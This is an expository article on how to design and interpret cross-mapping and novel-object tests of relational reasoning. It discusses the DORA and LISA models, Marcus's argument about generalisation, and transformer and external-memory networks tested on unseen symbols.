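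A threshold also depends on how the researcher measures similarity. Multiplying every relation similarity by five would turn a lead of 0.2 into a lead of 1 and lower the threshold from 0.89 to 0.62, without changing what the system had learned. Some mappers rescale similarities automatically. Lu and colleagues' mapper does this to emphasise distinctive similarities, so a threshold calculated afterwards partly reflects the mapper. It would be safer to also report the unscaled leads on the relation and on the objects.

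Some mappers have no weight that a researcher can adjust. In the Structure-Mapping Engine, the nearest equivalent is to add shared attributes until the mapper returns the feature match. That wouldn't work well in DORA, because extra features make little difference. A better measure there would be how similar the two roles can become before the mapping fails.

A mapper also needs a control that it should fail. If the researcher gives "cat chases mouse" and "mouse chases cat" identical codes, no mapper should reliably find the relational match. One that still does must be getting the roles from another source, such as the order in which the researcher listed the objects.

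## Running and scoring a cross-mapping test on learned relations

In 2018, Doumas and colleagues gave DORA a cross-mapping test on relations it had learned from screens of Breakout. Their procedure was:

1. Pick at random two copies of one relation that DORA has learned, such as two versions of "taller".
2. Bind each copy to new objects. The first object in each proposition must have the same features as the second object in the other, as in taller(square, circle) and taller(circle, square).
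3. Put one proposition in the focus of attention and the other in active memory, and let DORA map them.
4. Record the correspondences. Pairing the square with the circle is the relational match, and pairing the two squares is the feature match.
5. Repeat with a different pair of copies.

Using two copies makes the test a little harder because they can have different connections to irrelevant features. The roles in one copy must still be similar enough to those in the other for DORA to match them. The objects are new only in that DORA hasn't bound them to these relations before, so their features can be familiar.

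| Year | Source of the relations | Relations tested | Relational matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Breakout | Relations on one dimension, such as "taller" | 10 of 10 |
| 2018 | Breakout | "Greater than", with no particular dimension | 10 of 10 |
| 2020 | Breakout | Relations on one dimension | 10 of 10 |
| 2022 | Breakout and CLEVR pictures | Relations on one dimension | 100 of 100 |

Doumas and colleagues describe the 2020 test in almost the same words as the first 2018 test, so these may be the same ten runs. It would be safer not to add them together.

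### Interpreting a perfect score

A guesser gets 10 of 10 right about once in 1,000 attempts, and a pure feature matcher never does. Even the smallest of these tests is therefore good evidence that DORA was neither guessing nor matching on features alone, though it is much weaker evidence that DORA always succeeds.

An exact 95% confidence interval shows how much weaker. When all n runs succeed, the interval extends from L to 1, where

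Lⁿ = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/n)

L is the success rate at which a perfect score would occur only 2.5% of the time. It is about 0.69 for a score of 10 out of 10 and about 0.96 for 100 out of 100. A system that fails 30% of items on average therefore has a small chance of a perfect score on 10 items, but practically none on 100.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. In DORA's test, every run used the same arrangement of objects and the same mapper, and the relations came from a short list. In 2022, Doumas and colleagues named 17 relations that DORA had learned from Breakout, but some pairs, such as "above" and "below" or "wider" and "thinner", use the same two roles. Counting each such pair once leaves 12 relations. If DORA either always succeeds or always fails with a given relation, 100 runs contain at most 12 independent results, and the interval starts at about 0.74.

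The interval is even wider for estimating how often a newly trained network would pass. The relations in the 2022 test came from training on two sets of images. If that counts as a sample of two networks, the interval's lower bound is 0.16. The scores can't show which calculation is closest to the truth, because they include no failures that could reveal whether failures cluster in particular relations or networks.

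DORA's equations explain why the lookalike should lose, so we don't have to rely on the count alone. If the equations nearly guarantee that result, another hundred similar runs would add little, and varying the conditions would be more useful.

Some of the items may also have lacked a correct answer. The researchers give "same width" as an example of a relation the test could select. If a square and a circle have the same width, swapping them leaves the relation unchanged, so the roles support pairing square with square just as well as square with circle.

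In a footnote to the 2022 article, the researchers explain that DORA can represent a symmetrical relation either by binding both objects to a single role or by treating one object as the reference point and giving the two objects different roles. Only the second makes a cross-mapping possible. If the 100 runs included symmetrical relations with a single role, the perfect score on those runs would need another explanation, such as the order in which the objects fired. Anyone repeating the test should leave out symmetrical relations or show that their two roles have different features.

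### What the set-up supplies

The procedure sets the relation, so DORA never has to work out that height is the relevant one. A real pair of scenes might also contain "wider", "left of" and "same colour". The 2022 article acknowledges that DORA doesn't completely solve the problem of selecting the right relations from a large set when it learns a task from rewards. The 2018 test also used only refined relations, not the rough versions that DORA learns first.

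The procedure makes the bindings too. DORA doesn't look at the square and the circle and find that the square is taller. With completely identical objects, it couldn't. If the two squares are the same height and the two circles are the same height, then the two propositions require

height(square) > height(circle)

height(circle) > height(square)

These can't both be true. The test works only because the procedure can bind "taller" to an object without consulting the object's height.

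A test that started from pictures would have to let the lookalikes differ in height. Suppose the first picture has a square 60 pixels high and a circle 40 pixels high, and the second picture swaps the heights. DORA's input has one active feature for each pixel of height. The feature match pairs the two squares, which share 40 height features, and the two circles, which also share 40, for a total of 80. The relational match pairs the two tall objects, which share 60, and the two short ones, which share 40, for a total of 100.

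So on height alone, the relational match is also the better feature match. For the item to be a cross-mapping, the lookalikes must share more than 20 other features, such as shape and colour features, that the square and the circle don't share. A researcher could easily overlook this because the squares look alike to a person whatever their height.

Finally, each side of the published test contains only one relation, so once DORA has matched "taller" with "taller" role by role, nothing else in either situation can support a different answer. Adding relations would make the test harder by introducing matches that could support other answers, but it might also make the test easier. When several propositions are in DORA's focus of attention at once, DORA ignores the objects' features and uses only their roles. This rule comes from LISA and is based on the assumption that people normally consider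 one proposition at a time and consider several together only to work out their structure. The lookalikes therefore lose most of their influence as soon as the focus contains a second relation.

The published result is still nontrivial because DORA learned the roles from images and could recognise the same role in two separately learned copies, even though an identical object in the wrong role competed with the right answer. The test shows that the learned relations can support a cross-mapping after something else has selected and bound them.

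### What DORA has been compared with

The test would be more persuasive if another learning system had failed it, but none of the comparison networks in the three articles was tested this way. In the 2022 article, the researchers compared DORA with four networks, and only on Breakout and Pong. Two were deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each move from rewards. The others were a network trained on the correct moves and a graph network, which represents objects as connected nodes.

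The comparison networks output game moves, not correspondences, so to run a cross-mapping test, a researcher would have to extract their internal codes and give them to a separate mapper. This is possible, but until someone does it, the networks' failure to transfer to Pong is only weak evidence about whether their codes could support a cross-mapping. Playing Pong also requires linking relations to moves, and a network might fail at that step even if it represented the relations well.

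The same limit applies to the researchers' ablation, an experiment that disables part of a system to see what depends on it. They weakened the inhibitory connections between DORA's units from −1 to −0.1. This disrupted the regular firing that binds roles to fillers. They did it at two different times:

- In model A1, they weakened the inhibition from the start. The model learned no useful roles or relations. It still struggled with Breakout after 20,000 games and didn't transfer to Pong.
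- In model A2, they weakened it after the model had learned Breakout. The model had played well within 1,000 games, but it failed to transfer to Pong.

A2 would be the more useful model for a cross-mapping test because its relations are intact and only its later processing is impaired. If it still solved consistent items but chose the lookalike on cross-mapped ones, this would be good evidence that binding had failed. If it did badly on both, the cause could be more general. Weakening all inhibition also affects more than binding, because inhibition lets one unit win when several compete.

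A narrower way to change the binding in DORA is to change only s, the setting in its equations that controls how strongly a role and its own filler inhibit each other. The two fire one after the other when s is 1 and together, as in LISA, when s is 0. This change would leave the competition between different role-filler pairs in place. Comparing the two settings would show how much DORA's success depends on firing the role separately from the filler.

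Researchers could also change the inhibition gradually. Doumas, Morrison and Richland (2018), in *Individual Differences in Relational Learning and Analogical Reasoning*, used low, medium and high inhibition to simulate 71 children aged six and seven who had solved geometric analogies in eight sessions. Some children reasoned analogically throughout, some hardly ever did, and some started to during the study. Varying the inhibition both while DORA learned relations and while LISA reasoned with them reproduced the accuracy and the kinds of error in all three groups. The same method could show how weak inhibition must be before feature matches appear in cross-mappings.

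Hummel and Heaton ran the kind of comparison that the DORA test lacks. They gave the same tasks to architectures that differed in whether they could perform structure mapping and whether they could represent relations with several arguments. In one task, overlapping features initially made an object fire together with the wrong item in every architecture, and only the architectures with structure mapping overcame this. Another task required relations with several arguments, and an architecture with only mapping couldn't solve it. Because the architectures faced the same misleading features, the researchers could attribute success to a particular ability.

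### Simulating the hidden-sticker task

DORA has also played the preschoolers' hidden-sticker game. For the 2022 article, Doumas and colleagues used the relations that DORA had learned from Breakout after 850, 1,500 and 2,500 training trials. These stages represented children of about three, four and a half, and five and a half. At each stage, the researchers ran 50 simulations of 20 trials. A trial worked like this:

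1. The researchers created two rows of three objects, ordered by a dimension such as size. Each sparse object had features for its size, height, width, position and colour, ten for its shape, and four random ones. Each rich object had 40 random features instead of four, and another four for the kind of thing it was, such as a shoe or a bucket.
2. DORA sampled four of its learned representations that were strongly connected to the relevant dimension, and used two to describe each row. If it sampled a complete relation, it bound both of the neighbouring objects. If it sampled only the role "bigger", it bound only the bigger one.
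3. The child's row went into the focus of attention and the experimenter's row into active memory. The researchers chose one of the experimenter's objects at random to have the sticker.
4. On rich trials only, DORA picked one object from the child's row at random and compared its features with those of the sticker object. If their similarity was above 0.8, DORA connected the two before it began matching relations.
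5. DORA mapped the rows and chose whichever object corresponded to the sticker object. If it found no correspondence, it guessed, with a one in three chance of being right.

Early in training, DORA did poorly with both sparse and rich objects. At the middle stage, it did better with sparse objects but still poorly with rich ones. By the last stage, it was almost always right with sparse objects and did well with rich ones. The researchers describe this as a close qualitative fit to the children's results.

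Only DORA's learned relations changed between the stages, so better relations must have produced the improvement with sparse objects. Modellers have some freedom to fit the data by choosing when to stop training, but that freedom was limited here. In a simulation of a different study, the researchers used 1,000 trials for age four, 2,000 for five and 3,000 for six. The two later stages in the sticker simulation fit that scale exactly, although 850 trials is more than the scale would suggest for a child who has just turned three.

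The effect of rich objects has a different source. DORA calculated the similarity in step 4 as

similarity = 1 / (1 + Σ(1 − sᵢ))

where sᵢ is the activity of feature i. Two identical objects have a similarity of 1, however many features they have. One completely inactive feature lowers it to 0.5, which is well below the threshold. So the formula would connect two identical clay pots just as readily as two identical toy houses. Rich objects misled DORA more only because the researchers ran this step on rich trials and left it out on sparse ones. They justified this by arguing that people find richer objects harder to ignore.

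The size of the effect also depends heavily on this step. DORA picks one of three objects at random, so it finds the sticker object's twin on at most a third of rich trials. If there were always a twin and the resulting connection always decided the answer, the score with rich objects would be two thirds of the score with sparse ones. For the children's sparse scores of 54%, 62% and 95%, this rule predicts rich scores of 36%, 41% and 63%. The children actually scored 32%, 38% and 68% with rich objects. The added step could therefore produce roughly the right difference between rich and sparse objects even if the learned relations contributed nothing to it. The step may have had less influence in the simulation, since some sticker objects may have had no twin and the relations could sometimes override the connection.

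The step was probably necessary. Each row contained two relations, one for each pair of neighbours, so DORA's rule for several propositions would have made it ignore the objects' features. If the simulation followed that rule, the lookalikes couldn't have misled DORA on sparse trials. Its mistakes on those trials would have come from guesses made after poor or incomplete descriptions of the rows. In that case, the sparse trials weren't a strict cross-mapping test for DORA, although they were designed as one.

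The middle object is bigger than one neighbour and smaller than the other, so DORA had to combine two relations to identify it, an ability that the square and the circle don't test.

### Designing a stronger test

A better test could start from the same procedure, with randomly chosen copies of learned relations. For each pair of copies, the researcher would build a consistent item, a neutral item and a cross-mapped item. The published test had only cross-mapped items, and a network that just avoided lookalikes would get those right. Because all three items would use the same copies, a difference between their scores couldn't come from differences in the relations.

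The researcher should then vary how many features the lookalikes share. If each object has 20 features, the lookalikes could share 0, 5, 10, 15 or all 20. DORA's equations suggest that its accuracy should hardly change as the overlap increases, provided its roles are clean. Repeating the items with relations from several stages of training would show whether this is still true when the roles are rough. The researcher can't tell how close the system is to failing from a single perfect score with refined relations.

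Adding a competing relation would test whether the system can handle relations that support different pairings. Suppose that in the first scene the square is taller than the circle and to the left of it, while in the second the circle is taller but the square is still on the left. "Taller" supports pairing the square with the circle, while "left of" supports pairing each shape with its lookalike. Neither answer is right until the researcher specifies which relation matters or adds a third relation that supports the same pairing as "taller". In DORA, the researcher would also have to enter the propositions one at a time or switch off the rule that ignores objects' features, because otherwise adding the relation would remove the lookalikes' influence.

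A control with scrambled bindings would help identify where a correct answer comes from. The researcher swaps the objects' roles in a random half of the second propositions but scores the answers as if nothing had changed. If a system follows the bindings, its accuracy should fall to 50%, while if it relies on the listing order, its accuracy wouldn't fall at all.

The second control is a feature-only baseline, which replaces every role with the same blank role and pairs the objects by their features. It should get every cross-mapped item wrong. If it gets 30% right, then on those items the supposed lookalikes aren't the closest match in the system's own representation, so the items aren't cross-mappings for that system. The example with heights of 60 and 40 pixels shows how this could happen.

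| Version of a cross-mapped item | System that follows roles | Pure feature matcher | System that follows listing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Lookalikes share no features | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Scrambled bindings, original scoring | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| One blank role for every object | No roles to follow | 0% | 100% |

The last column applies when objects in the same role always have the same position in the list. Randomising the order would prevent this shortcut from working.

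If the test measures similarity instead of counting correct answers, the researcher should find the chance level by shuffling as well. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) compares the two sides of an analogy by similarity. One of its tests matches professions role by role, so that the doctor, patient and clinic correspond to the lawyer, client and law firm. It measures how similar the move from one item to another within a model's representations is on the two sides. Chance agreement was far from zero, because two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the pairing. When the pairings were random, the top 5% of results started between 0.54 and 0.87, depending on the material, so random pairings could easily produce an agreement of 0.5.

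The number of items needed depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. With 100 independent items of each kind, the difference between the consistent and cross-mapped scores could be uncertain by up to 14 percentage points in either direction. With 400 of each, the uncertainty falls to about seven points. Items that reuse the same relation or objects provide less information than independent items, so the researcher should report results for each relation separately.

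Training several networks from different random starting points and on different images would also help. If 20 of them all passed, the 95% interval for the pass rate among networks trained that way would start at 0.83. Testing one network on thousands more items can't establish that rate, because the sample would still include only one network.

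## Testing with novel objects and non-identical relations

In a cross-mapping, the objects' features favour the wrong answer. Researchers can instead make features useless by choosing objects that share no features across the two situations. Suppose a square is taller than a circle in one scene and a dax is taller than a fep in the other, where the dax and the fep are unlike anything in the system's training. The square should map to the dax, and the only basis for this mapping is that each is the taller object in its scene.

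As with the neutral items described earlier, a system that matches features or avoids lookalikes can only guess on these items. They can also show when a system has learned "taller" only as a relation among the shapes it was trained on. Such a system could answer correctly when the objects are squares and circles, in any roles, and still fail with the dax and the fep.

Researchers can also change the relation, for example from "taller" to "wider", to test whether a system can match relations that are only partly alike.

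### Mapping "taller" to "wider"

Doumas and colleagues ran this test on DORA alongside the cross-mappings. They picked pairs of learned relations whose corresponding roles shared about half their features:

- taller: more-height and less-height
- wider: more-width and less-width

In 2018, Doumas and colleagues tested DORA on objects that had no features in common, which they built from feature units added to DORA just for the test. DORA mapped the roles and objects correctly in all 10 runs, and did so again in all 10 runs with versions of "greater than" that had no particular dimension. In 2022, Doumas and colleagues repeated the test with relations on different dimensions, and DORA was correct in all 100 runs.

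DORA's equations suggest that mapping "taller" to "wider" is hardly more difficult for it than mapping "taller" to "taller". When "more-height" fires, the role "more-width" in the other situation shares one of its two features and receives an input of 1/3, while "less-width" receives 0. With two copies of "taller", the correct role also leads by 1/3, because the feature "height" supports both roles equally and so doesn't distinguish them.

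Rough roles would be harder to match. If "more-width" also had connections to eight irrelevant features, its input would fall from 1/3 to 1/11.

DORA's learned representations matter more here than in a cross-mapping between two copies of one relation. The Structure-Mapping Engine can match TALLER with WIDER only if somebody rewrites both in terms of GREATER. DORA learned "more" as a component of both relations, which fits Gentner's proposal that similar relations have some identical components.

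DORA had already used partial matches of this kind to play Pong, mapping the paddle's vertical moves to the horizontal moves it had learned in Breakout. But in 2018 Doumas and colleagues attributed that mapping to similar objects as well as similar relations, since both games have a paddle. The later test removes object similarity as an aid to mapping.

A useful variation would pair "taller" with "narrower". If the square is taller than the circle and the dax is narrower than the fep, the square should map to the fep, because both have the "more" role. A system that matches arguments by their order would map the square to the dax.

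### Completing an ordering of unfamiliar objects

In 2022, Doumas and colleagues also made six objects entirely from feature units that they added after training. Even the units for the objects' dimensions were new. The researchers took two learned copies of one relation, such as "bigger", and used them to write five propositions. Three went into DORA's focus of attention:

- R1: bigger(object 1, object 2)
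- R2: bigger(object 2, object 3)
- R3: bigger(object 1, object 3)

The other two went into active memory:

- R4: bigger(object 4, object 5)
- R5: bigger(object 5, object 6)

The right mapping pairs object 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6. It leaves R3 without a partner, which suggests the missing proposition:

- R6: bigger(object 4, object 6)

DORA found the mapping and inferred R6 in all 100 runs.

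Three objects can be paired with three others in six ways. The correct pairing preserves two relations, four preserve one, and the last, which reverses the order, preserves none. DORA had to use R1 and R2 together, because R1 alone fits R5 as well as it fits R4.

In DORA's mapping, an active unit in the focus inhibits all the units in memory that it doesn't map to. If it maps to none of them, it inhibits them all equally, which signals DORA to make the inference by recruiting a new unit of the same type. Hebbian learning then connects the new unit to the counterparts that DORA has already found, here the ones involving objects 4 and 6.

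DORA received a complete example, including R3, and copied its structure, which is different from working out that "bigger" is transitive. If R3 had been bigger(object 3, object 1), which contradicts R1 and R2, the same procedure should have produced bigger(object 6, object 4). The result is good evidence of analogical inference with unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't show that DORA would reject an impossible ordering.

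### Grades of novelty

An object can be new to a system in several ways:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The combination of features | Training included squares and cyan objects, but no cyan squares |
| The value of a feature | Training included small and medium objects, but no large ones |
| The features themselves | The object activates input units that no training object activated |

In 2022, Doumas and colleagues cited a study by Kim and colleagues in which a network judged whether two objects were the same. The network's accuracy fell to chance on objects with combinations of shape and colour that the researchers had withheld from training.

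Doumas and colleagues illustrate the problem of new values with a network that has a separate unit for each pair of positions. If it learns what to do when the paddle is at position 10 and the ball is at 11, that won't help when they are at 12 and 15. A unit that responds whenever the paddle is left of the ball would work in both cases, and on a wider screen.

Success with one kind of novelty doesn't guarantee success with another. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained networks on puzzles inspired by an IQ test and varied how the test puzzles differed from the training ones. Popular networks did poorly even when the difference was minimal. The researchers' own network did well on some kinds of difference and badly on others, which a single generalisation score would not have shown.

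Whether a feature counts as new also depends on how the system encodes it. *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) describes a data set in which the training objects are small and medium rubber cubes in four colours, while the test objects are large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours, including purple. Purple is a wholly new feature for a network with one input unit per colour, but only a new combination of values for a network that receives amounts of red, green and blue.

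### Marcus's argument about untrained units

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the popular networks of the time couldn't extend general patterns to features absent from their training. These networks learned by correcting their errors and had no built-in variables. Marcus pointed out that people readily extend such patterns to arbitrary items. For example, someone who learns that "blicket" is a verb can form "blicketing" at once.

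Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, gives a small example:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People usually answer 1111. But the last digit was always 0 in training, so 1110 fits the evidence equally well, and some networks give that answer.

The reason lies in how error correction changes a network's weights. A typical rule is

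Δw = η·δ·x

where w is the weight of a connection from an input unit, η the learning rate, δ the error signal at the receiving unit, and x the activity of the input unit. If each digit has its own input unit, x is 0 for the last digit in every training example. Its weights never change, however long training lasts, so they keep their random starting values. The last output unit, meanwhile, learns to stay off. The network may learn to copy the first three digits perfectly, but this doesn't affect the separate weights for the fourth.

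The argument applies only when a network uses several units to encode one variable. If a single unit encodes a number by its level of activity, a connection with a weight of 1 copies any number, including one far outside the training range. But such a network can't learn an arbitrary list, like people's telephone numbers.

Marcus claimed that to follow general rules, networks need some way to keep variables separate from the values they take, such as a separate bank of units for each variable or units that fire in a common rhythm. DORA's timing is another way to do this. Roles in DORA have their own connections to features such as "more", so the roles still work when an object's features are new.

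Marcus cites an experiment with seven-month-old infants as evidence that people generalise in this way. The infants listened for two minutes to sequences with one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then attended longer to new syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to new syllables in the familiar pattern, such as "wo fe wo". The test syllables were new to the experiment, but the infants had heard speech all their lives, so the sounds were probably not wholly new features.

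### What later networks show about the argument

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied tasks such as learning to label AA and BB "same" and AB "different", then judging CC and CD. They proved that fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, fail with unseen symbols however much training data they receive, as Marcus argued. They also proved him wrong about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which can succeed if the training data are sufficiently large and varied.

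Transformers have this advantage because they compare the positions in their input with one another. For the string QQR, the comparisons can be written as

1 1 0
1 1 0
0 0 1

where 1 marks two positions with the same symbol. ZZK gives exactly the same table. A network that uses the table doesn't need to have learned anything about Z or K. In fact, the proof trains only the network's last layer and leaves all the others with random weights.

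The proof covers tasks in which the answer is a number, such as +1 for "same". Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that large transformers fail when the answer is an unseen symbol, even if they only have to copy it. Adding one trainable parameter to each attention head makes copying easier and corrects this failure.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained small transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" and then replaced the letters with tokens (units of text) that had never appeared in training. The standard transformer failed. With a copying mechanism and 9,600 different training symbols, it could solve puzzles with one unseen symbol, but not puzzles in which every symbol was unseen.

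Part of the reason is that training makes the unseen symbols nearly identical. Each token has a vector that starts out random and therefore distinct. Lazić and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, one training step multiplies the distance between two unseen tokens' vectors by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay (a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at each step), r a limit on the size of the network's internal codes, and p the highest probability that the network gives either token. As the network learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches 0. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the vectors move closer together at every step.

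This is worse than the situation Marcus described, in which the untrained weights stay random, because random vectors would still let the network tell two new symbols apart. Lazić and colleagues confirmed this by freezing the vectors at their starting values, which let the transformers reason with unseen symbols.

Researchers who want novel objects for a test need to check that the model can tell them apart. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, include 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, their vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). If a model confused two of these tokens in a cross-mapping, it might have failed to distinguish the objects rather than failed to bind them to roles. Invented words made from familiar tokens avoid this particular problem.

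### Binding in an external memory

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built a network that separates roles from fillers in the way Marcus recommended. It has a memory with two columns, called keys and values, and processes a series of images as follows:

1. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, which the network stores as a value.
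2. A second part of the network, the controller, writes a key beside it.
3. When another image arrives, the network compares it with the stored values and retrieves mainly the key beside the closest match, along with a measure of how close the match is.
4. The controller receives the key and this measure, but never the image.

Suppose the images follow the pattern ABA. The third image matches the first, so the controller receives the first image's key again. This happens whether A is a cat or a shape the network has never encountered.

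Webb and colleagues trained a network on four tasks using 100 images of written characters, withholding up to 95 of the images from training. The tasks were to judge whether two images were the same, match pairs by whether their members were the same, complete a set of three, and continue a pattern such as ABA. The network was at least 95% accurate on the withheld images in every task. It still succeeded on the first task when the researchers withheld 98 images, which left two images and four problems for training.

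Six other types of network received the same problems. Some, including a transformer, handled new images in the easier conditions, but none did so in the most extreme ones. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020) reports that one of the six, the Neural Turing Machine, which also has an external memory, did only slightly better than a network without one. The paper attributes the new network's success to keeping the two streams of information separate.

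The network still generalised when Webb and colleagues replaced its encoder with a random projection. This helps explain how it avoids the problem of untrained units. The encoder only has to give a new image a distinctive code that will match when the image appears again, which it can do without having learned anything about the image.

These results support Marcus's remedy, but they don't show that the network would pass a cross-mapping test. All four tasks depend on which images are the same, and the memory retrieves keys by resemblance. If the network had stored cat 1 with a key for "chaser", cat 2 would tend to retrieve that key even while a mouse was chasing it. The controller would need other information to correct the mistake. A network could therefore do extremely well with novel objects and still match objects by appearance when lookalikes swap roles.

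Relying on resemblance also makes the network fragile. In 2023, Webb and colleagues cited experiments by Vaishnav and Serre in which shifting the images slightly or adding visual noise significantly impaired the network's performance. A test with novel objects should vary how each object looks each time it appears.

### When a pass is built in

A sceptic could object that some systems can't fail a novel-object test. If a mapper doesn't use the objects' features, it makes no difference whether those features are familiar, new or absent. A hand-written program that matches CHASES(x, y) with CHASES(z, w) would pass with any objects, despite having learned nothing.

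The objection has some force against the ordering test. The researchers supplied the bindings, and DORA normally ignores objects' features when its focus contains several propositions. If it did so here, new features couldn't have made the mapping harder. The objection is weaker against the mapping from "taller" to "wider", which depends on DORA having learned that the two relations share "more" and "less".

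Researchers could answer the objection by adding an item that a mapper can solve only by using the new features. Suppose the dax and the fep are as tall as each other in both scenes. Their roles are then interchangeable, so only their features indicate that the dax should map to the dax. The researchers would combine this item with a cross-mapping of the same objects, in which the dax is taller in one scene and the fep is taller in the other.

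| Item | Ignores features | Uses only features | Uses features when roles don't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different new objects in each scene | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Same new objects with swapped roles | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Same new objects with interchangeable roles | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A system that passes all three items must have overridden the new features in the second and used them in the last. The researchers would again have to list the objects in random order.

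These items still supply the bindings. A researcher could remove that help by giving the dax and the fep familiar heights, say 60 and 40 pixels, making all their other features new, and letting the system work out which one is taller. The system would then have to pick out height from many unfamiliar features, and it could fail at that step even with a perfect mapper.

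## Testing relations with different numbers of arguments

"Taller" and "wider" differ in meaning, but both take two arguments. People also seem able to match relations that take different numbers of arguments. Doumas and colleagues give the example of bigger(Sam, Larry) in one situation and big(Susan) or small(Joyce) in another. Most readers will pair Susan with Sam and Joyce with Larry. Nearly all models of analogy rule out these matches under what Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, called the n-ary restriction, which allows a relation with n arguments to match only another relation with n arguments.

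### Why ordinary notation blocks the match

In ordinary notation, BIGGER(Sam, Larry) is a list with two places, and nothing in the list indicates what either place means. A mapper that obeys parallel connectivity pairs first argument with first and second with second. If the other proposition is BIG(Susan), Larry has no partner, so the match is illegal. (BIG and BIGGER are also different predicates, so the rule that relations must be identical would block it too.)

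It isn't enough to relax the rule and let the spare argument go unmatched. BIG(Susan) would then give the right pairing, but only because Sam happens to come first. SMALL(Joyce) would pair Joyce with Sam as well. To get Joyce right, the mapper would have to consider pairing her with either place. In general, if one relation has m arguments and the other has n, and m is no larger than n, there are

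n! / (n − m)!

ways to give each of the m arguments a different partner. That makes two ways for BIG and BIGGER, and six for a two-place and a three-place relation. Matching by position allows only one way for any two relations of equal arity. Hummel and Holyoak thought that models kept the restriction partly to limit the number of possible matches, and partly because their methods for keeping a mapping consistent depended on it.

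### Matching one role at a time

DORA represents bigger(Sam, Larry) as more-size(Sam) + less-size(Larry). Every predicate then takes one argument, so the restriction doesn't rule out any matches. Big(Susan) can match more-size(Sam), leaving less-size(Larry) unmatched. The mapper can choose between the two roles by their content, without using their position.

Splitting the relation only helps if the roles also share features with the predicates they should match. A program that treated "big" and "more-size" as unrelated symbols would still find no match. Hummel and Holyoak tested how much overlap LISA, DORA's predecessor, would need. In one simulation, Abe is tall and Bill is short, while Chris is taller than Dean. They gave "tall" four features, one of which it shared with the first role of "taller than", and did the same with "short" and the second role. This overlap was enough for LISA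 to pair Abe with Chris and Bill with Dean.

They also tried mapping two propositions onto one:

- taller-than(Abe, Bill)
- taller-than(Bill, Charles)
- top-to-bottom(top, middle, bottom)

The role "top" included three of the four features of the taller person's role, and "bottom" included three of the four features of the shorter person's. "Middle" combined the features of both, since the person in the middle is taller than someone and shorter than someone else. When LISA processed the two "taller than" propositions together, it paired Abe with the top, Bill with the middle and Charles with the bottom. Hummel and Holyoak acknowledge that the exact numbers of features are arbitrary, but argue that the general pattern is plausible because a system could learn the three-place relation by adding up the roles that each object plays in the two-place ones.

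Some overlap is essential for LISA. If two situations share no features at all, it can't map them, however well their structures correspond.

### Evidence from people

The evidence that people make these matches is weaker than the examples suggest. Hummel and Holyoak listed 14 phenomena that a model of analogy should explain, and they marked these matches as plausible but without direct evidence. They cited the thought experiment about Abe and Chris, and an older proposal that people solve ordering problems by arranging the items in a mental array. If people do that, they map two-place relations onto something with three or more places, but this is inferred from a theory of reasoning, and nobody observed the mapping itself. In 2018, Doumas and colleagues again relied on examples.

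In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could tell people that Sam is bigger than Larry, then ask which of the two corresponds to Susan, who is big. However, people might choose Sam without thinking about roles, because "bigger" contains the word "big" and Sam is named first. Asking about Joyce, who is small, would avoid both problems.

Some indirect evidence comes from children. In 2022, Doumas and colleagues simulated a 1974 study by Nelson and Benedict, who showed children two similar objects, such as fences, and asked which was taller or shorter. Error rates were 34% at about age four, 18% at about five, and 5% at about six. In the simulation, DORA described the objects with relations or single roles it had learned, such as larger(object 1, object 2). The question "which is bigger?" was represented only by the role "more-size". DORA answered with whichever object it mapped to the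 question, and guessed if it found no match. Its errors fell with training much as the children's did with age.

So the simulation often treated a one-argument question as a match for a two-argument relation. The children may have done this too, but they could also have looked at the fences and applied the word "taller" directly.

### How DORA performed

The main test of DORA went as follows:

1. Choose a learned relation at random, such as "bigger", and bind it to two objects to make bigger(object 1, object 2).
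2. Create a one-place predicate that shares half its features with "more-size" and none with "less-size".
3. Bind this predicate to object 3, which shares half its features with object 1 and the other half with object 2.
4. Let DORA map the two descriptions. The right answer pairs object 3 with object 1.
5. Repeat the test with a predicate that shares half its features with "less-size" and none with "more-size". The right answer is now object 2.

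In 2018, DORA mapped each role correctly in all 10 runs. It also succeeded in all 10 runs with versions of "greater than" that were not tied to a particular dimension. In 2022, it mapped each role correctly in all 100 runs.

Testing both roles matters because a mapper that always chose the first argument would get every item right for one role and wrong for the other. Random guessing would get all 20 runs from 2018 right about once in a million attempts.

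DORA's equations explain this result in the same way they explain the match between "taller" and "wider". If the roles are clean, the new predicate activates the correct role and gives the other one no input.

The researchers made the one-place predicate by hand, and this helped DORA more than it might seem. "More-size" consists of "more" and "size", and "less-size" of "less" and "size". A predicate that shares nothing with "less-size" can't include "size", so the feature it shares with "more-size" has to be "more". It is therefore closer to "tall" than to "big". (The same requirement rules out relations such as "same width" if their two roles have identical features.)

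DORA might not learn a version of "big" that includes "more". Its circuit produces "more" by comparing two objects, but it could learn "big" from the absolute sizes of a truck and an elephant. If the learned predicate included "size" but not "more", both roles of "bigger" would receive the same input and DORA would have no basis for choosing between them. A rough version of "more-size" might still have connections to large absolute sizes, which would help DORA choose.

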